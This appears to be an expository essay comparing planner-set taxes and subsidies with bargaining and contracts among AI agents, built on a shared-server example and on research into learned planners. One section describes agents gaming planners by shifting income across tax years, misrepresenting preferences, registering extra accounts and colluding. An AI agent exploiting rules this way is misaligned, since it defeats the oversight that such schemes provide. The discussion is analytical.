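# Planner-set incentives versus bargaining and contracts among AI agents

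## Externalities and the two ways to correct them

An externality is an effect of an agent's action that falls on others rather than on the agent. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' extra laundry, so the factory emits more smoke than it would if one person owned it and all the houses around it. Economists have two standard remedies. A public authority can change what the action costs, usually with a tax or a subsidy, or the people affected can bargain with one another and pay for the change they want.

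The same choice now arises for AI agents, software systems that take a general instruction from a person or a firm and carry it out over many steps with little supervision. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what happens when such agents buy, sell and bargain on behalf of different people. If the agents also share a scarce resource, one agent's use of it can delay the work that another agent is doing for its owner.

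Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a small version of this in *Worse Together*. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run a queue of jobs overnight, and all the jobs drew on one budget of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models) that was too small to complete them all. With the model Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best achievable value. A coordinator, a single agent that decides for all users, reached 64%. Uncounted harm probably explains only part of that gap. In the larger teams many agents never acted at all, and charging for tokens would not obviously fix that. Still, the gap gives some idea of how much value can be lost when owners will not hand every decision to a single agent. The two remedies keep the agents separate and change their incentives.

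### A shared server

Suppose agents A and B work for different owners on one server. A gains 12q − q² from running q jobs. The first job adds 11, the second adds 9, and each further job adds 2 less than the one before, so the sixth adds 1 and a seventh would lose 1. Each job A runs slows B's work and lowers B's payoff by 4.

If A counts only its own gain, it runs six jobs and gains 36, while B loses 24, so welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is 12. The fifth job brings A only 3 and the sixth only 1, but each reduces B's payoff by 4. If A stops at four jobs, it gains 32, B loses 16, and welfare rises to 16. This is the maximum, because the fourth job still brings A 5, more than the 4 that B loses. In calculus terms, A's marginal gain is 12 − 2q, where q is the number of jobs. A alone continues until this reaches zero, at q = 6, but welfare is highest where it equals B's loss per job,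 at q = 4.

At the optimum, A's four jobs still harm B by 16. Banning A from the server would reduce welfare to 0, which is worse than letting A do as it likes.

### Pigou's remedy

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He described a gap between the private net product of an investment, which the investor collects, and its social net product, which also includes the effects on other people. The two differ, for example, when a lighthouse serves ships that pay no toll, or when a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. Pigou did not use the word "externality", as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), it entered the literature only in the late 1950s, with Francis Bator.

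Pigou thought that rewriting contracts could not close this kind of gap, because the person who suffers is not a party to the contract. He allowed an exception for the rabbits when the two neighbours are landlord and tenant, since they can settle the damage in the rent. He concluded that the state should step in, most obviously with "bounties and taxes". *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) quotes his further claim that for each harmful industry one particular rate of tax would have the best effect. Economists now call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge on an action equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others.

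On the server, the right charge is 4 a job. A then keeps 12q − q² − 4q and stops at four jobs, because a fifth would bring in 3 and add 4 in charges. Whoever sets the charge is a planner, a party outside the game that can change the agents' payoffs without their consent. A ends with 16, B still loses 16, and the planner collects 16. Welfare is 16 only if somebody benefits from that revenue, for instance because the planner hands it back in amounts that don't depend on the number of jobs. If the planner threw the money away, the agents together would be worse off than with no tax.

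The rate also has to be right. At a rate of 2 per job, A runs five jobs, and at 6 per job it runs three. Welfare is 15 in both cases.

### Paying for fewer jobs

B could also pay A to run fewer jobs. Cutting back from six jobs to four costs A 4 and saves B 8, so any payment between 4 and 8 leaves both better off. They will not agree on a deeper cut, since dropping the fourth job would cost A 5 and save B only 4.

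This assumes that A may use the server as it pleases. If B instead has a right to an undisturbed machine, A starts from zero jobs and has to buy permission to run any. Four jobs are worth 32 to A and harm B by 16, so the two can agree on any price between 16 and 32. A fifth job is worth only 3 to A, and B would need at least 4 to accept it, so A again runs four jobs. The table uses the midpoint of each price range.

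| Arrangement | Jobs | A ends with | B ends with | Planner collects | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 36 | −24 | 0 | 12 |
| Tax of 4 a job | 4 | 16 | −16 | 16 | 16 |
| A holds the right, B pays 6 | 4 | 38 | −22 | 0 | 16 |
| B holds the right, A pays 24 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

Who holds the right affects who pays but not the number of jobs. The difference in payment is large, and A's owner will much prefer 38 to 8.

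In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) made this argument with the example of a herd of cattle that strays onto a neighbour's crops, where the third steer destroys $3 worth. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that steer means paying the farmer $3. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and keeping it means forgoing that payment. The third steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the herd is the same size. Coase thought the exact payment would depend on how shrewdly each side bargained.

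Coase also objected to asking only how to restrain whoever causes the harm. Protecting the farmer harms the rancher, so the problem "is to avoid the more serious harm". Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm at a smaller loss than the one causing it. Suppose B can move its work to another machine at a loss of 10. The best plan is then for B to leave and A to run six jobs, which yields 36 − 10 = 26. B would also leave under a tax of 4 a job, since it would lose 16 by staying. But if the planner left the tax in place, A would still run only four jobs, even though its jobs no longer hurt anyone, and the total would be 22. Two bargainers have a reason to find the better plan, because it gives them more to divide. A well-informed planner could also find it and drop the tax.

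A tax or rule that restrains A treats B as having a right to an undisturbed server. Libecap (2016), in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities*, reads Coase as objecting that economists assigned such rights without noticing, and without asking whether they had picked the right party.

### Games, threats and contracts

Studies of learning agents usually describe such situations as Markov games. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each agent at every step. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. An agent's payoff is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The server as described is a game with a single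 step. It would need more states if, say, today's jobs left a backlog for tomorrow.

Theorists predict what selfish agents will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs, but such an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Suppose A threatens to run ten jobs unless B pays it 15 to run four. Ten jobs would cost B 40, and four jobs plus the payment would cost it 31, so B pays if it believes the threat. But A would earn only 20 from ten jobs, compared with 36 from six, so it has no reason to carry out the threat if B refuses. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, so B never pays more than 8 in such an equilibrium.

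Many of the studies concern a social dilemma, in which each agent does best by acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest example, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) has a social dilemma with four language-model agents, which play households that have spare electricity by day and need it at night. Each aims to keep its own supply going, and none is told to protect the reserve they share, but drawing it down too far cuts their own later supply. The server case is slightly different because A loses by cutting back, so cooperation makes both agents better off only once B can make a side payment,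 a transfer of payoff that depends on what A does.

A contract makes such payments binding. Here, "contract" means an agreement that takes effect only if every party consents. A payment rule that one side imposes is an incentive scheme, though much of the economics literature calls both contracts. In an example from Christoffersen and colleagues, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, any agent that defects pays the other 1.5, so the payments cancel if both defect. A lone defector now ends with −1.5 instead of 0, and the cooperator with −1.5 instead of −3. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents will sign because they each expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

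### The Coase theorem

The general claim behind the cattle and server examples is the Coase theorem, which has no agreed wording. Medema found dozens of versions, many of them conflicting, and Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, translated several readings into set theory and found some of them false. A common core is that if rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing and agreements are enforceable, rational agents will bargain to an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. A stronger version adds that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights, as it is for A and B with their four jobs.

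Each condition does real work, and the server makes it easy to see what happens without it.

If neither agent knows whether A has the right to run jobs freely, B cannot tell what it would be buying. The problem also appears among agents that must learn their payoffs by trial and error. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) reports a result by Scheid and colleagues that, without property rights, the best joint outcome can be out of reach for two such learners, and that suitable transfers restore a version of Coase's result.

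Bargaining also has transaction costs, the costs of reaching and policing a deal. Suppose these are 5. When A holds the right, a deal would raise welfare from 12 to 16, a gain of only 4, so the agents make no deal and A runs six jobs. When B holds the right, the server sits idle without a deal and welfare is 0, so they make the deal and end up with 11. The number of jobs A runs now depends on who holds the right initially, and in this example welfare is higher when that is A, the agent that causes the harm.

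Enforcement matters because A has a motive to cheat. Once B has paid A to cut its jobs from six to four, A gains another 4 by going back to six. If B expects this and the bargain cannot be enforced, B will not pay.

Deryugina and colleagues note that the formal proof also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, that they value a thing the same whether or not they own it, and that their wealth does not affect the outcome. For example, if B holds the right and A must pay in advance but has only 10, A can compensate B for only two jobs, so it runs two instead of four.

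Coase's 1960 article gave no formal proof and did not mention a theorem. George Stigler introduced the name "Coase theorem" in the 1966 edition of a textbook, for the claim that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". Medema counts 14 of the article's 44 pages on the bargaining result, and much of the rest is about what happens when transactions are costly. Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption" in the article. But standard theory made that assumption, and he used it to show Pigou's followers that the tax is unnecessary when transactions cost nothing.

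Environmental economists still disagree about how far the Coase theorem applies in practice. Deryugina and colleagues reviewed the field's textbooks and found six that treat the theorem as a curiosity, eight that consider it useful in certain circumstances, and three that present bargaining over assigned rights as a workable policy. Coase himself, in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), called the theorem a stepping stone towards the study of economies with transaction costs. He granted that taxes or regulation might work better than private negotiation in those economies, and thought the only way to find out was to study what governments actually do.

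## The case for a planner that sets the incentives

On the shared server, the tax of 4 per job leaves A with 16 instead of 36, and A's owner would never sign an agreement on those terms. A planner doesn't need the owner's consent, so it can raise welfare even when the agent causing the harm ends up worse off.

In general, a planner that can reward and punish without limit can add the other agents' payoffs to each agent's own (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, 2018). Every agent then earns the total and has no reason to do anything except maximise it. On the server, A would get 12q − q² − 4q, the same as it keeps under the tax. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), likewise, a planner that can reshape the agents' costs as needed can always reach the social optimum.

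Paying every agent the total is expensive, though, because with N agents the planner has to put in N − 1 times the total. For A and B that is 16, and for a thousand agents it is 999 times what they produce. A flat fee per agent would recover the money, if the planner has the power to charge one. The cost matters a lot when the payments are money rather than just numbers in a training program, and several of the methods below try to get the same effect for less.

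Large groups also favour the planner. The planner can set a single price per job for two agents or two thousand, although the price has to be higher if each job slows more of them down. With bargaining, a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and each pair might have something to negotiate. The experiments in this section stop at 100 agents, so the claim about thousands is based on the simplicity of the rules, not on a test.

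A planner can also aim for a fair division. The planner on the server collects 16 and can give all of it to B, which leaves A with 16 and B with 0. It could also pay out other fixed amounts, and A would still run four jobs. When A and B bargain, the division depends on who held the right and who haggles better.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged how fairly a planner shared out coins. In each group, one player received 10 coins a round and three others received between 2 and 10. They could pay into a pool that grew before the planner divided it among them. The researchers trained the planner on simulated human players to win as many votes as possible. It learned to repay players according to the share of their own coins they had put in, and to return little to anyone who put in less than about half. New groups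 of players preferred the trained planner's payouts to those set by the researchers' own rules or by human planners.

### Predicting the next learning step

If a planner knows the game, it can calculate the right charge. Baumann and colleagues wanted a planner that could find the charge while the agents were still learning to play. In their experiments, two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The planner sees both actions, then raises or lowers each agent's payoff by up to 3.

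Ordinary trial and error works badly here. Welfare, which they measure as the sum of the original payoffs, does not depend directly on what the planner pays. The payments only change what the agents learn, and the benefit arrives later. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead:

1. Each agent i has a parameter θᵢ that sets its probability of cooperating. Write Vᵢ for its expected original payoff and Vᵢᵖ for its expected payment from the planner. The agent moves its parameter in the direction that raises the sum of the two, by Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ), where ηᵢ is the size of its learning step.
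2. The planner predicts these moves and works out what welfare V will be after them. For small steps this is approximately V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV.
3. The planner changes its own parameters θₚ in the direction that raises this prediction: Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ∇ᵢV.

In the last formula, ∇ᵢV is the direction in which a change in agent i's behaviour would help everyone. The term before it measures how far a change in the payment rule would push agent i in that direction. The planner strengthens the payments that push agents in that direction. Baumann and colleagues also gave the planner a small penalty for large payments.

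In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other agent 0. Whatever the other agent does, switching to cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Total welfare rises by 2, so the planner rewards cooperation, and any reward above 1 shifts the agent's learning from defection toward cooperation.

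They also tried two other social dilemmas. In Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets only 2, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but an agent may still defect for fear of being the lone cooperator, who gets 0. In Chicken, an agent may be tempted to defect because a lone defector gets 3.5, but it has no reason to defect out of fear, because a lone cooperator gets 2 and mutual defection gives each agent only 1. The agents began with a 25% probability of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The table gives the probability that both cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

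| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 rounds after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survives in Stag Hunt because it is already a Nash equilibrium there, and the agents only need help to reach it. In the other two games at least one agent gains by defecting, so cooperation decays once the planner has gone. The runs behind the Chicken figure varied widely. A planner that stays on, however, needs to intervene less and less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the rare defection took less in extra payments than rewarding cooperation, and those payments fell towards zero.

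Two variations weaken the result. When the planner could only transfer payoff between the agents, mutual cooperation dropped to 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, the agents can get stuck both defecting, and a transfer can't make that outcome worse for both at once. When the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, even though the planner paid out several times as much.

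The method also needs each agent's internal parameters. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may want to hide these and suggest estimating them from behaviour. A planner would probably have to estimate them when the agents have different owners. The method can work with more than two players, since they also got cooperation from ten agents in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Learning a Pigouvian tax

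In these games the harm is immediate. On a real server or fishing ground it can build up over many steps, and a planner has to charge for consequences that nobody has felt yet. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, designed a learned Pigouvian tax for such cases. They define the externality of agent i's action aᵢ in state s as

Eᵢ = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a\*₋ᵢ, aᵢ),

where Q is the expected total reward of all agents from then on, with later rewards counting for less, and a\* is the best joint action. The second term keeps everyone else at their best action and lets i do what it actually does. The difference is the welfare lost through i's choice.

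This formula differs slightly from Pigou's tax because Q includes agent i's own reward. In the server example, the formula would charge A nothing for four jobs, 1 for five and 4 for six. After the charge, A would have 32, 34 and 32, so it would run five jobs, which is one too many. A Pigouvian tax would charge A only for the harm to B, and A would run four.

The flaw may matter little in practice, because the planner never computes the formula. At each step it sees the full state and everyone's actions, then picks a tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent. Each agent puts its tax rate times its reward into a pool and receives its allowance rate times the pool. The planner learns to set these rates by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the agents' total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance. Hua and colleagues prove that the best such planner has the same qualitative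 effect as their ideal tax, but only if one ignores how the agents influence one another.

The first test of LOPT was Escape Room, a game in which one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door if enough others pull a lever. Every move otherwise carries a penalty of 1, so no agent has an incentive to pull the lever for another's benefit. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two pullers. LOPT reached the optimum in both versions by taxing the agent that escaped and rewarding those that helped. A rival method, in which agents learn to reward one another, came close but was less stable.

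Cleanup is a harder game. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but waste in the water stops apples from growing, and cleaning it up earns nothing. With two agents, LOPT came close to the highest possible welfare. With five agents on a larger map, it beat the three other learning methods tested. One agent cleaned full-time and received allowances, two picked apples and were taxed heavily, and two did some of both. Hua and colleagues still want to reduce the amount of computation a central planner needs.

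### Taxing a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) had a planner set income taxes in a small economy. Its 4 or 10 agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins, and some earn much more per house than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it divides the revenue equally among the agents. It sees their incomes and trades but not their skill, and it applies the same tax schedule to everyone.

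One version of the planner maximised the agents' utilities weighted by the inverse of their income, so that poorer agents counted for more. The other maximised equality multiplied by productivity.

The agents and the planner both learned by reinforcement learning, which makes training unstable. Every change in tax rates changes what the agents should do, and agents that haven't yet learned to earn income give the planner misleading feedback. Heavy taxes early on can teach agents to stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the agents' penalty for working first and taxes afterwards. They kept tax rates almost random for a while so that the agents would learn to cope with any schedule. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps, and when it started too soon, it failed to improve.

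In a simple economy of 100 agents who each made one decision, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives optimal rates from the income distribution and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In the richer economy with 4 agents, the planner beat the Saez rates by 8% on weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With 10 agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently, but in the richer economy a higher rate on the best builder made it buy less wood and stone, which cut the gatherers' incomes.

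Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that governments would adopt the tax schedule the planner found. It took more than half of each extra coin an agent earned at every income level, and up to 80% from some of the poorer agents.

### Paying only as much as necessary

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) argue that methods that reshape agents' rewards usually assume control over how the agents train and ignore what the intervention costs. Their planner is a principal, the economist's term for a party that pays an agent to carry out a task. They call its payment rules contracts, but the principal sets them alone, so they are incentive schemes. The principal can never charge the agents, so they have little reason to object. On the server, the principal would pay A 4 to stop at four jobs, whereas the tax would have raised 16.

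The principal may see only the outcome, not the agent's action. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' examples, effort costs the agent 0.8 and brings a good outcome with probability 0.9, while slacking costs nothing and brings one with probability 0.1. If the principal could see effort, it would pay 0.8 for it. If it can pay only for good outcomes, it must offer 1 for each, because the agent then expects to gain 0.1 whether it works (0.9 − 0.8) or slacks. The principal expects to pay 0.9 when the agent works, which is 0.1 more than if it could see effort.

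To extend this to many steps, the method alternates between solving the agent's problem and the principal's. It finds the agent's best response to the current payments, then finds the action the principal wants in each state and the smallest payments that will make the agent take it. If each problem is solved exactly, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a T-step game in at most T + 1 rounds.

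For several agents, Ivanov and colleagues added the requirement that the recommended action be best for each agent whatever the others did. They tested this on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid and earn 1 for each coin of their own colour and 0.2 for each coin of the other. A selfish agent collects both colours. The principal's payments brought the agents to the welfare of a fully cooperative pair and amounted to just over 30% of that welfare. New agents trained from scratch under the finished scheme followed its recommendations in 80–90% of states and did about as well. Paying out the same budget as a fixed share of welfare worked much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

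### Planners since 2025

Newer planners are often language models. The planner in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets taxes and learns in context, from the text in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Each tax year, the prompt includes the distribution of incomes and utilities and the tax schedules that have worked best so far. The planner can change the rate for each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. A hundred simulated workers, with incomes modelled on US census data, then adjust their hours. The workers and the planner all run on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

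The planner did better with longer tax years. When a tax year lasted 8 steps, too short for the workers to adapt, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% at 128 steps. Removing the prompt sentence that told the planner to settle on a good tax schedule once it had found one lowered welfare from 85% to 63% of the best achievable.

In Karten and colleagues' test with the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the actual federal rates, with each worker's utility weighted by the inverse of income. A grid search around the planner's schedule raised it by 114% over the federal rates, which is about 10% more welfare than under the planner. A schedule from the Saez formula also beat the planner's in a three-bracket test with purely rational workers. According to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but these results show the opposite. A fairer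 reading is that a small language model achieved most of the gain and a conventional search added the rest.

The 93% figure also calls for some caution, because part of the gain may come from improving workers' simulated opinions of their taxes. In that test, workers lost a large part of their utility if they were dissatisfied with their taxes, and a language model judged whether they were.

In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. For the first 40 months, its rates did no better than the Saez or US rates, measured by equality multiplied by productivity. They then did better than both for the rest of the simulation, perhaps because the model could change its priorities as the economy changed.

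*Economic World Model* (2026) builds on this work by using a language model as a planner that proposes several policies, simulates their effects and picks one. Its tax policies scored about 6% higher than those of a model that decided directly, and the advantage persisted when an epidemic hit the economy.

Control theorists have worked on planners with mathematical guarantees. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner learns the agents' costs from their responses while steering them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers agents whose actions change the state of a shared system over time. The planner announces in advance how each agent's tax or subsidy will depend on that state and on the agent's own action.

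### What a planner has to get right

A planner that optimises well will also optimise a bad objective well. The planner in *Economic World Model* maximises GDP, and people worked longer hours under its tax policy than under the direct model's. GDP includes what they produced in those hours but not the leisure they gave up. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, even the ranking of the older tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez rates always scored higher than the US rates on weighted utility, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

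Letting the agents choose the planner doesn't protect every agent. Karten and colleagues held elections in a society of three workers, and two of them kept electing each other as planner. The third ended up with about 25% less utility. One safeguard is to require that the scheme leave no agent worse off than it would be without the scheme. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its planner. The requirement gives up part of the planner's advantage of not needing the agents' consent. The tax on A would fail it even if A got all of the revenue back, because A would end up with 32 instead of 36.

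The planner also has to measure what it charges for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) stresses that a designer can't control the agents' actions or their private information and has to work through payments. LOPT avoids most of the difficulty because it can observe everything that happens in a simulated world. On a real server, a tax per job works only if jobs are alike. If A can pack two jobs into one, it halves its tax without helping B. The agents' private costs and values are a further problem.

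Finally, the planner needs the power to pay or charge agents. Baumann and colleagues' planner did worse in two of three games when it had no money of its own, and Ivanov and colleagues' principal needs a budget of almost a third of welfare. The agents in all these simulations also cannot leave their planner. Real owners could move their agents to a platform with lower charges, or hold back investment for fear that the planner will raise its rates later.

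### Gaming the scheme

The best-documented case of agents gaming a planner comes from *The AI Economist*. High earners learned to shift their work between tax years so that more of their income was taxed at low rates. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, but if it earns all 200 in one year, it pays 80. This strategy depends on rates that fall as income rises, as they did in parts of the learned schedule. Zheng and colleagues did not see it under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income.

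The agents paid less while obeying the rules. The simulation made it impossible to hide income. The planner lost more revenue as use of the tactic grew, but it still collected the most revenue and achieved the highest welfare of any system tested. This is encouraging, but the planner and agents had trained together, so the planner had already adapted to this particular tactic.

Agents can also misrepresent their preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) analyses a regulator that infers each agent's profile from its choices and tailors a subsidy to that profile. An agent that already prefers the sustainable option might imitate one that doesn't to get a larger subsidy. To do so, it has to make some choices it dislikes, so it gains only if the extra subsidy outweighs the downside of those choices. A uniform tax can't be manipulated this way because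 it doesn't depend on the agent's inferred profile.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) classifies the ways in which actors exploit rules. For example, some companies set up shell firms to claim a tax incentive several times. Others stay just below a threshold or move their business to wherever the rules are loosest. Collusion is a separate category because a rule that assumes independent actors can fail when they coordinate. Software agents might find several of these strategies easier than people do. An agent can easily register extra accounts, and a tax that exempts small users would give it a reason to register many.

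Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a learned planner is not guaranteed to withstand such behaviour. Someone could train an agent specifically to disrupt it, much as researchers construct images that fool a vision system. They also warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape the final rules have a reason to behave differently while the planner is still learning from them.

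## The case for bargaining: transaction costs and what AI does to them

A planner is costly to run because it must measure harm, collect charges and close loopholes. Bargaining has costs too, and economists have long thought them prohibitive when a harm affects many people. The newer case for bargaining is that AI agents will greatly reduce these costs. This argument builds on a theory of transaction costs that began with a question about firms.

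### Why firms exist

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Workers change jobs in a market because another job pays more, but they change departments within a firm because a manager tells them to. If coordinating work through prices cost nothing, firms wouldn't need managers to do it.

Coase answered that using prices costs something. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work it will need. But managers make mistakes, and organising gets harder as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

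A large firm would never do worse than a set of small firms if its owner let the divisions run themselves and stepped in only when that helped. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for his work on transaction costs, argued that the owner can't credibly promise to do this. The owner controls the accounts and can shift a division's profits to itself, so the people running the division have less reason to make any.

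### Choosing between imperfect arrangements

Coase wrote in his 1960 article on harmful effects that the parties to a bargain have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it.

Coase compared bargaining with three alternatives: putting both activities under one firm, government regulation, and leaving the harm alone. A government can do some things cheaply because it can compel people and has a police force. But its administration can be very expensive, it faces political pressure but no competition, and its general rules will sometimes apply to cases they don't fit. He thought regulation was most likely to help with problems such as smoke, where many people are involved.

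The best arrangement is therefore the one that leaves the most welfare after its running costs. On the shared server, cutting A from six jobs to four raises welfare by 4. If a bargain costs 1 to make and a tax costs 3 to administer, the agents should bargain. If those costs are reversed, the tax is better, and if both cost more than 4, A should keep running six jobs. Setting the tax wrongly also reduces the gain. A tax of 2 a job, half the correct rate, raises welfare by only 3, so it is worth choosing over an accurate tax only if it costs at least 1 less to run.

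Applying the rule requires a rough idea of when bargaining will have high transaction costs. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, starts from bounded rationality and opportunism. People try to act sensibly but can't foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps, and some people will exploit a gap when the stakes are high enough.

How much damage this does depends on the transaction. Uncertainty makes it worse because more surprises expose more gaps. An investment that is worth much less with any other partner also makes it worse, because its owner can't easily walk away when the current partner asks for new terms. Frequency matters too in Williamson's earlier work, because a special arrangement, such as a standing arbitrator, is expensive to set up and worthwhile only if the parties deal with each other often. The theory predicts that people will buy standard goods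 on the market, but will bring a transaction under one owner when it needs specialised investments and surprises can easily disrupt it. Researchers had run more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006, and the reviews Williamson cites found broad support for it.

Williamson complained that policy analysts counted the transaction costs of markets but assumed that governments had none. He proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that could be introduced with a net gain. Critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair. The test applies equally to comparisons of real markets with a perfect planner and comparisons of real planners with negotiation without transaction costs.

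### Krier's argument

The most ambitious claim for AI comes from Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The argument has five steps:

1. Externalities are everywhere. Krier cites a 1986 paper by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who traced them to imperfect information and incomplete markets.
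2. Planners don't know enough to correct them well. How much noise a street will put up with, and at what price, emerges only from the residents' own choices, so planners fall back on blunt rules.
3. The people involved do know, and could make better deals themselves. Mostly they don't, because finding one another, negotiating and enforcing a deal costs too much.
4. Personal AI agents will remove most of that cost. Each will know its user's preferences and negotiate with millions of other agents, and work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.
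5. The state can therefore leave most of the pricing of externalities to the agents.

Krier's main example is a delivery truck planning a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent posts a high price for diesel trucks. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If the detour costs $2, the truck avoids a street whose residents ask for $3 in total and pays to use one whose residents ask for $1. A uniform charge would treat both streets alike. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents can drop the price to zero.

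One resident could still block a deal by demanding an absurd sum. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer form a club, in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and the software turns these figures into a single offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks that exaggerating gains nothing and only risks losing the deal. But if every owner has to agree, exaggerating can pay off, because the common price can't be below the highest figure entered and whoever enters that figure sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 50, and the developer would pay up to 80 each. If all three are honest, they get 50 each, but the third owner can raise the price to 70 by entering 70.

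Krier also proposes that anyone who names a price should regularly pay a percentage of it, which makes exaggeration costly. That would probably work better, but an owner who intends to hold out has no reason to join a club that charges such a fee. Somebody would have to impose it, which would make it a planner's tax.

The state keeps a large role as what Krier calls a "framework guarantor". It decides who holds which rights at the start, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier would begin with existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. Courts step in when a trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay. The state also bans acts that nobody could price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Communities could make some decisions, including those about a neighbourhood's character, by a vote in which wealth doesn't count.

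Readers raised further objections on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One said that suppliers may not want to use computing power and messages to bargain with each consumer, even if they lose some customers by refusing. Another said that people could already price many more things than they do, but hate doing so. If so, high transaction costs are only part of the reason such deals are rare.

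### Which costs fall and which rise

Krier's fourth step is a prediction about costs, which economists have examined in more detail. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically but create new problems, and they leave the net effect on welfare open. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, makes the stronger claim that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. AI's effect on transaction costs seems to differ from one part of a deal to the next.

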